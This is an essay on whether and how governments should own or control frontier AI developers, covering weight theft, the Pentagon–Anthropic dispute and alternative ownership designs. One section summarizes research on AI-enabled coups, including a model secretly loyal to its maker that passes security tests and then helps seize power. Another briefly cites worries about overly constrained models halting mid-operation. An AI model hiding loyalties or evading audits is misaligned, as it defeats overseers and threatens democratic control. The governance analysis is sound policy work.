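In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI with Middle Eastern oil before governments nationalized it. American and British companies held contracts, called concessions, that gave them exclusive rights to land in the producing countries. Today companies such as Nvidia sell governments "sovereign" data centers and models. They warn that these sellers may define sovereignty on their own terms, leaving countries that paid for independence still reliant on a foreign company's technology.

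This warning is more useful to countries that buy AI from abroad than to a government that wants to nationalize a developer. As Yew and colleagues acknowledge, oil companies paid governments for access to a resource, while AI companies sell one. A producing country could expel the company and keep the oil. When Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, British technicians left and foreign buyers boycotted the country. Exports almost stopped for three years, but the oil was still in the ground when they resumed. An AI laboratory that lost its staff and customers for three years would have little left to sell.

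### What the government would be buying

An AI developer's most valuable product is a file that, unlike Norway's Statfjord oil field, can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Nationalization would make the government the model's legal owner, but anyone else with the weights and enough computers could still run it. A government that feared misuse would first have to secure the weights, and it could order a private company to do that without buying the company.

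Models also lose their lead quickly. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one with similar scores in mathematics and programming. Britain's Labour government took over the coal mines in 1947, about a year and a half after its election in 1945, and the coal was still as good. If Congress took that long to nationalize an AI developer, the model that prompted the takeover would probably be out of date. The government would in effect be buying the ability to make the next model, which depends on researchers, computers and much more money.

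AI laboratories' leads over their rivals may not stay short. The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on how models are getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If a laboratory could use its best model to build a better one before its rivals caught up, its lead would grow. A government that owned that laboratory would have far more power than the owner of an oil company, and mistakes in overseeing it would be harder to correct.

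For now, much of the ability to build the next model lies with employees, who can quit. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A minister who told OpenAI to delay a model could meet the same resistance. Employees could also use this power to protect the public, by refusing to build something abusive. Either way, the threat to leave works best when they have somewhere else to go, and merging all the laboratories would remove the alternatives. The threat will also weaken as AI does more of the research.

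Fewer outsiders can also judge whether an AI model is safe. Norway's regulator could hire petroleum engineers who had worked on similar platforms, but nobody has long experience with a newly released model. Judges also have trouble assessing the technology. At a May 2026 hearing on whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic's models, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

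Some of the most capable outside critics work for other AI companies. In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon had the skill to find or recognize a possible fault and was free to report it. If the government owned all the laboratories, it would employ many of the people best able to criticize its models.

### Rulers who need fewer people

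Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who controlled the Soviet army and the KGB tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler who nationalizes an oil company gains money to pay soldiers, but the soldiers can still refuse orders.

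Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen, each available to people in different positions.

A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company or government project could instead make a model secretly loyal to themselves. The model would pass its security tests, an army would put it in charge of weapons, and it would then help its maker seize power. Senior people in a laboratory or a government could also keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computers and persuade the public, while their opponents had nothing comparable.

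Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes that AI becomes more broadly capable than people and that armies trust it with weapons, which they might be slow to do. One defense is to train models to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his coauthors recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best models, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But whoever controls a model's training can also change what it refuses to do. A developer can retrain one model and install it everywhere, without having to win over thousands of soldiers as a general planning a coup would.

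State ownership would bring military command and control over AI training closer together. An American president commands the army, but private executives control the training of the AI models it uses. If the government owned the developer, the president could appoint the person in charge of training. Private ownership keeps the two powers separate only as long as the president and the executives are unwilling to help each other.

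### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares how one merged project and several separate ones would affect racing, the security of model weights, and concentration of power. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI.

A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could also slow down separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's models or customers demand safer ones.

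The effect on the race with China is less clear. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling American computers saved four months, the lead would grow from six months to ten, and the project could spend some of that time on safety. But if China responded by merging its laboratories and saved five months, the American lead would shrink to five. Bureaucracy could reduce it further. China might well respond, since Chinese analysts already see American laboratories as part of a national security program. The Cairo Review reports that they cite Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency.

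The security of the weights involves a similar trade-off. Suppose three laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 14 percent. A single laboratory with government protection would be safer as long as its risk stayed below that. But it would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson thought merging was more likely to keep the weights from terrorists than from China, which has the skill and money to keep trying. They also saw no reason in principle why the government could not protect several laboratories.

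They worried most that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with, and fewer independent experts could detect a secret loyalty. A law could require the project to share its models and submit to outside checks, but politicians could repeal it, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good models to survive.

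Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging projects would probably do more harm than good. They stressed how uncertain this was, and thought the difference between a well-run and a badly run project mattered more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power for even a small improvement in safety.

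This is an argument against merging laboratories. A government can merge laboratories without owning them, and it can also own several and keep them separate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Los Alamos and Livermore. But one president could still appoint the leaders of every state laboratory, so several state laboratories would be less independent than several companies.

### The case for a government project

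Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more worried about misalignment. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far beyond human ability to cause extinction by default. They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be high under both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They rated the risk of misuse as low under a national project, because one owner could limit who had dangerous models, and high under private development. They rated the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under private development. They consider both paths unacceptable and want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

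Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a stronger case for public control. In its scenario, the first AGI quickly builds much more capable systems, and the project that owns them might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. That project would then be a world government in practice, whatever its founders had intended.

The essay argues that a company would be badly suited to hold political power because nobody designed corporate boards for that purpose. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him could outwit the board or ignore it. If the board did keep control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of the public. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and a better record of limiting rulers. A government would also probably take over a private project at the last minute, so carefully preparing a public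 one might be wiser.

The essay argues that a project run by several democracies would be preferable to one run by the United States alone, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, and countries outside it would share the benefits and get assurances about their sovereignty. The essay claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes such a project more attractive, not that it would be best overall.

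It also contains a good argument for private ownership. A project run by a company is the least likely kind to become a world government, because the government of the company's home country has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. A national government that ran the project would face no such check at home. Other countries could threaten it, but that is a dangerous way to hold a government to account.

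Supporters of nationalization already point to the laboratories' Pentagon contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) adds records of close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The news site The Intercept had to sue to get these records. Secret dealings between a president and a private laboratory could be as dangerous as a state laboratory, and might be harder for Congress to supervise.

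### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One of those relationships broke down in public in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for work forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

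Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told him that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree to provide Claude without its limits on such uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security.

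After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth also declared it a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits.

The courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its models inside military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority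 found it reasonable to distrust a supplier that refused these uses and rejected the retaliation claim.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

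If the government had owned Anthropic, most of this could not have happened. Hegseth would not have needed to negotiate a contract, because the president could have replaced Amodei with someone who agreed. A dismissed director would have had a weak case in court, since the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. The public would probably not have seen the emails between the company and the Pentagon, which became evidence in the lawsuit. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic might have been working for the same government.

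The dispute also shows how little a private company can prevent. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Its refusal made the disagreement public and forced the government to defend itself in court, but the military could still turn to suppliers that had not objected and use their AI for the same purposes. The government also remained interested in Anthropic. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the NSA was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

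### Who should set the limits?

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons might still object to letting Amodei decide, because voters did not choose him and cannot remove him. A different executive could use the same power to withhold AI from an army defending its country, or demand a policy change in return for it. The appeals court worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

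This is a good reason for elected officials to set the limits, but the defense secretary is not the only official who can claim to speak for voters. The demand to allow any lawful use came from a memorandum from Hegseth, not from a law passed by Congress. Allowing any lawful use also leaves people exposed wherever the law is out of date. For example, American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A model could study the movements of millions of people in detail, which human analysts could never do.

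Congress could forbid this, and could require a human decision before a weapon kills someone. Such a law would apply to every supplier, including a government-owned laboratory, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by choosing a more compliant company. Someone would still have to detect violations, and neither Anthropic's contract nor a change of owner would ensure that. Inspectors would need access to the military's records of how it used the model, and protection from the officials whose orders they were checking.

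## Ownership designs other than full nationalization

The sole owner of a company can collect its income, vote on major decisions, veto product releases, and appoint and remove the people in charge. Full nationalization moves all four rights to the state, but lawyers can also divide them among different holders. Anthropic divided them before it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes a class of shares, held mainly by business partners, that earns income but carries almost no votes. A trust holds shares that elect most of the directors but earn nothing. The founders jointly hold a single share that also earns nothing but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A government could likewise hold one of the four rights without the others. Seven designs divide them as follows:

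| Design | Income | Votes | Veto on release | Appointing and removing leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive public fund | Partly the public | Private shareholders | The company | Private shareholders |
| Safety-only golden share | Private shareholders | Private shareholders | The state | Private shareholders |
| Public developer beside private ones | None, if the model is free | Public institutions | The developer itself | Public institutions |
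| Public laboratories and computing utilities | Public bodies | Congress and local owners | Not settled | Public bodies |
| Multinational company | Member countries and investors | Member countries, by weight | Members, by supermajority | Members choose the contractor |
| Foundation or trust | Mostly investors | Divided | A safety committee at OpenAI; unclear at Anthropic | The foundation or trust, wholly or in part |
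| Regulation alone | Private shareholders, after tax | Private shareholders | A regulator | Private shareholders |

### When the safety staff advise a delay

Suppose the public owns half of an AI developer, and the safety staff advise holding back a new model for three months. The delay would cost the company $2 billion in profit, half of it the public's. The staff estimate a 1 percent chance that the model, if released now, would help someone cause $300 billion of damage, and they think three months of work would remove the danger. The expected damage is $3 billion, more than the lost profit, so the delay is worthwhile unless customers would lose a great deal by waiting.

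If a minister holds the public's shares, the warning reaches the minister only if the managers and the board pass it on. The minister must then weigh a sure loss of $1 billion against an accident that will probably never happen, or may happen under a successor. The minister can press the board to wait, or let the release go ahead and later say the decision was the board's, as British ministers did with pit closures.

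An independent fund would hear the warning through the directors it appoints. If its only legal duty is to maximize returns, it will probably favor release, because the delay would cost it $1 billion, while an accident would cost it only its share of what the company had to pay. If the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, a 1 percent chance of paying that much is an expected loss of $200 million, and the fund's half is $100 million. A fund required to put safety first would want the delay, but it might control only half the board. A tied vote would then block the release if the board must approve each one, but not if the chief executive can release models unless the board objects.

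With an outside regulator, the company would have to submit its safety findings and wait for permission. The regulator receives none of the profit, so it has little reason to hurry. It may be too cautious, because people blame a regulator for an accident it allowed but seldom notice a useful model it held back. It might also delay a model whose expected damage was only $300 million, even though the delay would cost the same $2 billion.

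The three arrangements also differ in what happens when nobody acts. The minister's company would release the model. The fund's company would too, unless its board had to approve releases. The regulated company would have to wait.

### A fund that takes the money and leaves the votes

Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. It may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. It publishes how it votes but runs none of the companies. The central bank manages the fund at a distance from ministers. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state's voters approved in 1976, also spreads its money across many investments. A fund for AI could go further and hold non-voting shares.

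Ministers could not use such a fund to give a friend the chairman's job or hold down prices before an election, so it would lack much of what made Crédit Lyonnais and the Coal Board useful to politicians. But the fund's income would be less secure. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's fund, but politicians decide how to spend the earnings. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the annual dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly twice that, and the state supreme court upheld the veto.

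A fund also needs a way to acquire its shares. Norway and Alaska bought theirs with oil revenue. If a government bought AI shares at the market price, that price would already reflect the profit investors expected, so the public would earn more than it would from other shares only if the companies beat those expectations. To give citizens a share of gains they would otherwise miss, the government would have to tax the companies or receive the shares for free.

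People who want public control object that a passive fund would do nothing about dangerous models. The fund's supporters can reply that a regulator can veto such models instead. But even a passive owner may be reluctant to lose money. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which its fund sells shares on ethical grounds, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its holdings in technology giants such as Microsoft and Amazon.

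### A veto for safety only

The government's golden share in US Steel protects jobs and investment. A golden share designed for AI safety would instead cover decisions such as releasing a model with dangerous abilities, moving its weights abroad, or weakening the company's written safety rules. Private shareholders would still receive the income, vote on other matters and choose the chief executive.

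Giving an independent outsider a veto would guard against what happened at Chernobyl and Aberfan, where no such outsider had effective power to stop the danger. The veto would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, because thieves can steal a model, and the company can misuse it, before the public sees it. The holder would also need the right to test models and talk to the staff, so that it can learn about dangers that call for a veto.

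An official could also use the veto to bargain, approving a $10 billion release only in return for a data center in a swing state or a friendlier chatbot. The best safeguard is to make the veto narrow and open to challenge. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on powers that three governments had kept over privatized companies. It struck down the French and Portuguese powers, which gave officials wide discretion, but accepted Belgium's vetoes over two gas companies. Belgian ministers could oppose only certain decisions, had to act by a deadline and give reasons, and could be challenged in court.

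### Switzerland's public model

A government can also build its own models and leave private developers alone. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights.

The project was cheap by the industry's standards. *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), a blog post, reports that the wider Swiss AI Initiative received a grant of 20 million Swiss francs in December 2023. The money came from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutes that includes both universities. The other main contribution was time on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS provided more than 10 million hours on its graphics chips (GPUs) for Apertus and some more specialized models.

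Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs on Alps, and would have taken about 23 days on the whole machine. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $12 million to $18 million. By comparison, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apertus used too little computing power to count as a large model under Senator Sanders's bill.

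Apertus is much more open than most downloadable models, which come as finished weights with little information about the training data. The Swiss team also published its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the data. It trained Apertus only on openly available data, with text in 1,811 languages. If website owners had opted out of AI crawling, the team removed their pages, even from copies made before they did.

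*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, and that the project knew of at least 70 organizations or projects using it. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. A news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (CSCS, 2026).

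Apertus is well behind the leading models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses it for clients, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can understand images and audio and reasons better. But the 70-billion-weight model still does much worse than other downloadable models of its size at programming and mathematics, and the Zurich agency Liip has not yet considered it good enough for client projects. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus, despite its openness, reproduces biases found in large commercial models.

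Public institutions hold all the rights to Apertus except income, which they gave up by letting anyone use the model for free. They also judged its safety themselves, testing by hand whether it would help with things like chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing that justified delaying its release. The risk was small because the model was so far behind the frontier. A state laboratory that approved its own frontier model would repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake, and if it published the weights, it could never recall them.

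Spain and Singapore have similar projects. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained a 40-billion-parameter model for Spain's ALIA program, which aims to serve Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician speakers. AI Singapore saves money by adapting other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project. It based one version on Apertus because researchers can see exactly what went into that model.

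Public AI projects such as Apertus don't give the public any control over OpenAI or Google. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The best argument for such projects is that they give public offices another supplier and train people who know how to build a large model and can check what companies tell the government. Aberfan's council had no such experts when the Coal Board assured it that the tip was safe.

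### Public laboratories after a crash

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want much larger public developers, but only if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. They would then split each company in two. The researchers would work in public laboratories overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. The data centers would become utilities, like waterworks, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

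The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and focus on making AI useful. They would train only on properly licensed data and take no money from advertisers. Salaries would follow civil-service scales, and executives and investors would get no generous payoff.

Waiting for a crash would spare the public today's prices. Dividing the companies might also make bad results harder to hide, as it seems to have done when Indian states separated their power plants from the rest of the electricity business. But the plan doesn't name anyone who could stop a dangerous model. The low salaries are another weakness. Schneier and Sanders say unhappy researchers could leave if any private laboratory could still pay them more. Google probably could, because it has advertising income.

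Readers of Schneier's blog objected that private buyers would buy what was left of the companies without public money, and that the current administration would not run the laboratories for the public good. Schneier and Sanders have a better answer to the first objection, because a private buyer might keep only the profitable parts, while they want to preserve whatever is useful to the public. The second is harder to answer because agencies under the president would be exposed to the influence of whoever held that office.

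The companies also show little sign of failing so far. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

### A company that several countries own

Several governments could jointly own a developer so that no single president controlled it. The usual model is Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members contributed capital, earned a return on it, and voted in proportion to their use of the system.

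The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. Intelsat's satellites reached every inhabited region by 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, and the members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

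Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts this design to AI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and share control with eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Companies could buy shares in the income but would get no votes. Other countries that behaved well would divide 10 percent of the equity, half in equal shares and half in proportion to population. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models.

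Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a release alone, and so could any four of the others together. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. A president could dismiss the American representative, but that alone would not get a model released.

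Persuading Washington to accept such limits would be difficult. Forethought replies that the United States chose to share Intelsat even though it had the technology to build the network alone, and that it depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. But AI has far more military uses than communications satellites did, and the armed forces kept separate satellites for secret communications. The proposal's author has since become more doubtful about it, partly because he thinks commercial incentives might solve more of the safety problem than he had expected.

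The plan also leaves open who would oversee the contractor. The governments would own the models, but company employees would run the tests, much as contractor employees do at the American weapons laboratories.

### Foundations and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an unelected body some power over their directors. This is meant to keep investors from pushing the company to abandon its mission, and it also keeps politicians out of board appointments.

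The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint and remove every director of the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. In the ordinary course, an internal group advises on the risks and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

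The Foundation and the company are mostly run by the same people. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to overrule themselves to stop a release. The best reply is that the other two both work on safety. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined it in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they could verify.

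The Foundation's share of the income has so far done little for the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 of those interests, although most of the wealth was in shares rather than cash.

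Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three. The Trust can therefore choose a board majority, which could dismiss the chief executive, but the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker could not find a clear rule on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

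The Trust may also be weaker than it looks. Before the current share structure existed, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together still can. The Trust's governing agreement was not public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's defenders can point out that changing the structure requires several groups to agree, and that most companies give outsiders without shares no power over the board.

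Citizens cannot elect or remove the trustees or the Foundation's directors. Attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's agreement, but they cannot choose the people who exercise its powers.

### Regulation without shares

The last design leaves income, votes and appointments with private owners and gives a regulator the veto. It separates ownership from regulation most strictly, because the state would have no AI company of its own to protect. Fines would also work better, since none of the money would come out of the public's investment.

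*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how such a system could grow in stages. At first, a developer would have to notify the government before a large training run. Later, it would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station does. It would also have to protect its weights from theft. Auditors could check data centers for undeclared training by sending coded challenges to random chips, since a late response could mean the chip was busy with a secret run. Finally, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to allow each potentially dangerous release. A company that refused to cooperate would not get advanced chips.

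The paper uses computing power to decide which models need this scrutiny. It acknowledges that the system would work less well if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less computing power. The regulator would then need to test smaller models too, and could easily run short of experts, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in the 1970s.

Public ownership would not solve the problem that critics of regulation see in the airlines' capture of the Civil Aeronautics Board. The same companies would still lobby the same officials, who would now have a financial reason to agree with them. Fixed terms, published test results and a ban on taking industry jobs would make capture harder, although fixed terms protect American regulators less since the Supreme Court's FTC ruling.

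Unlike regulation, a tax could give the public a share of an AI company's profits, as Norway's does with oil. The rate would probably have to be lower than Norway's 78 percent, because an AI company could move its profits abroad more easily than an oil company tied to a Norwegian field.
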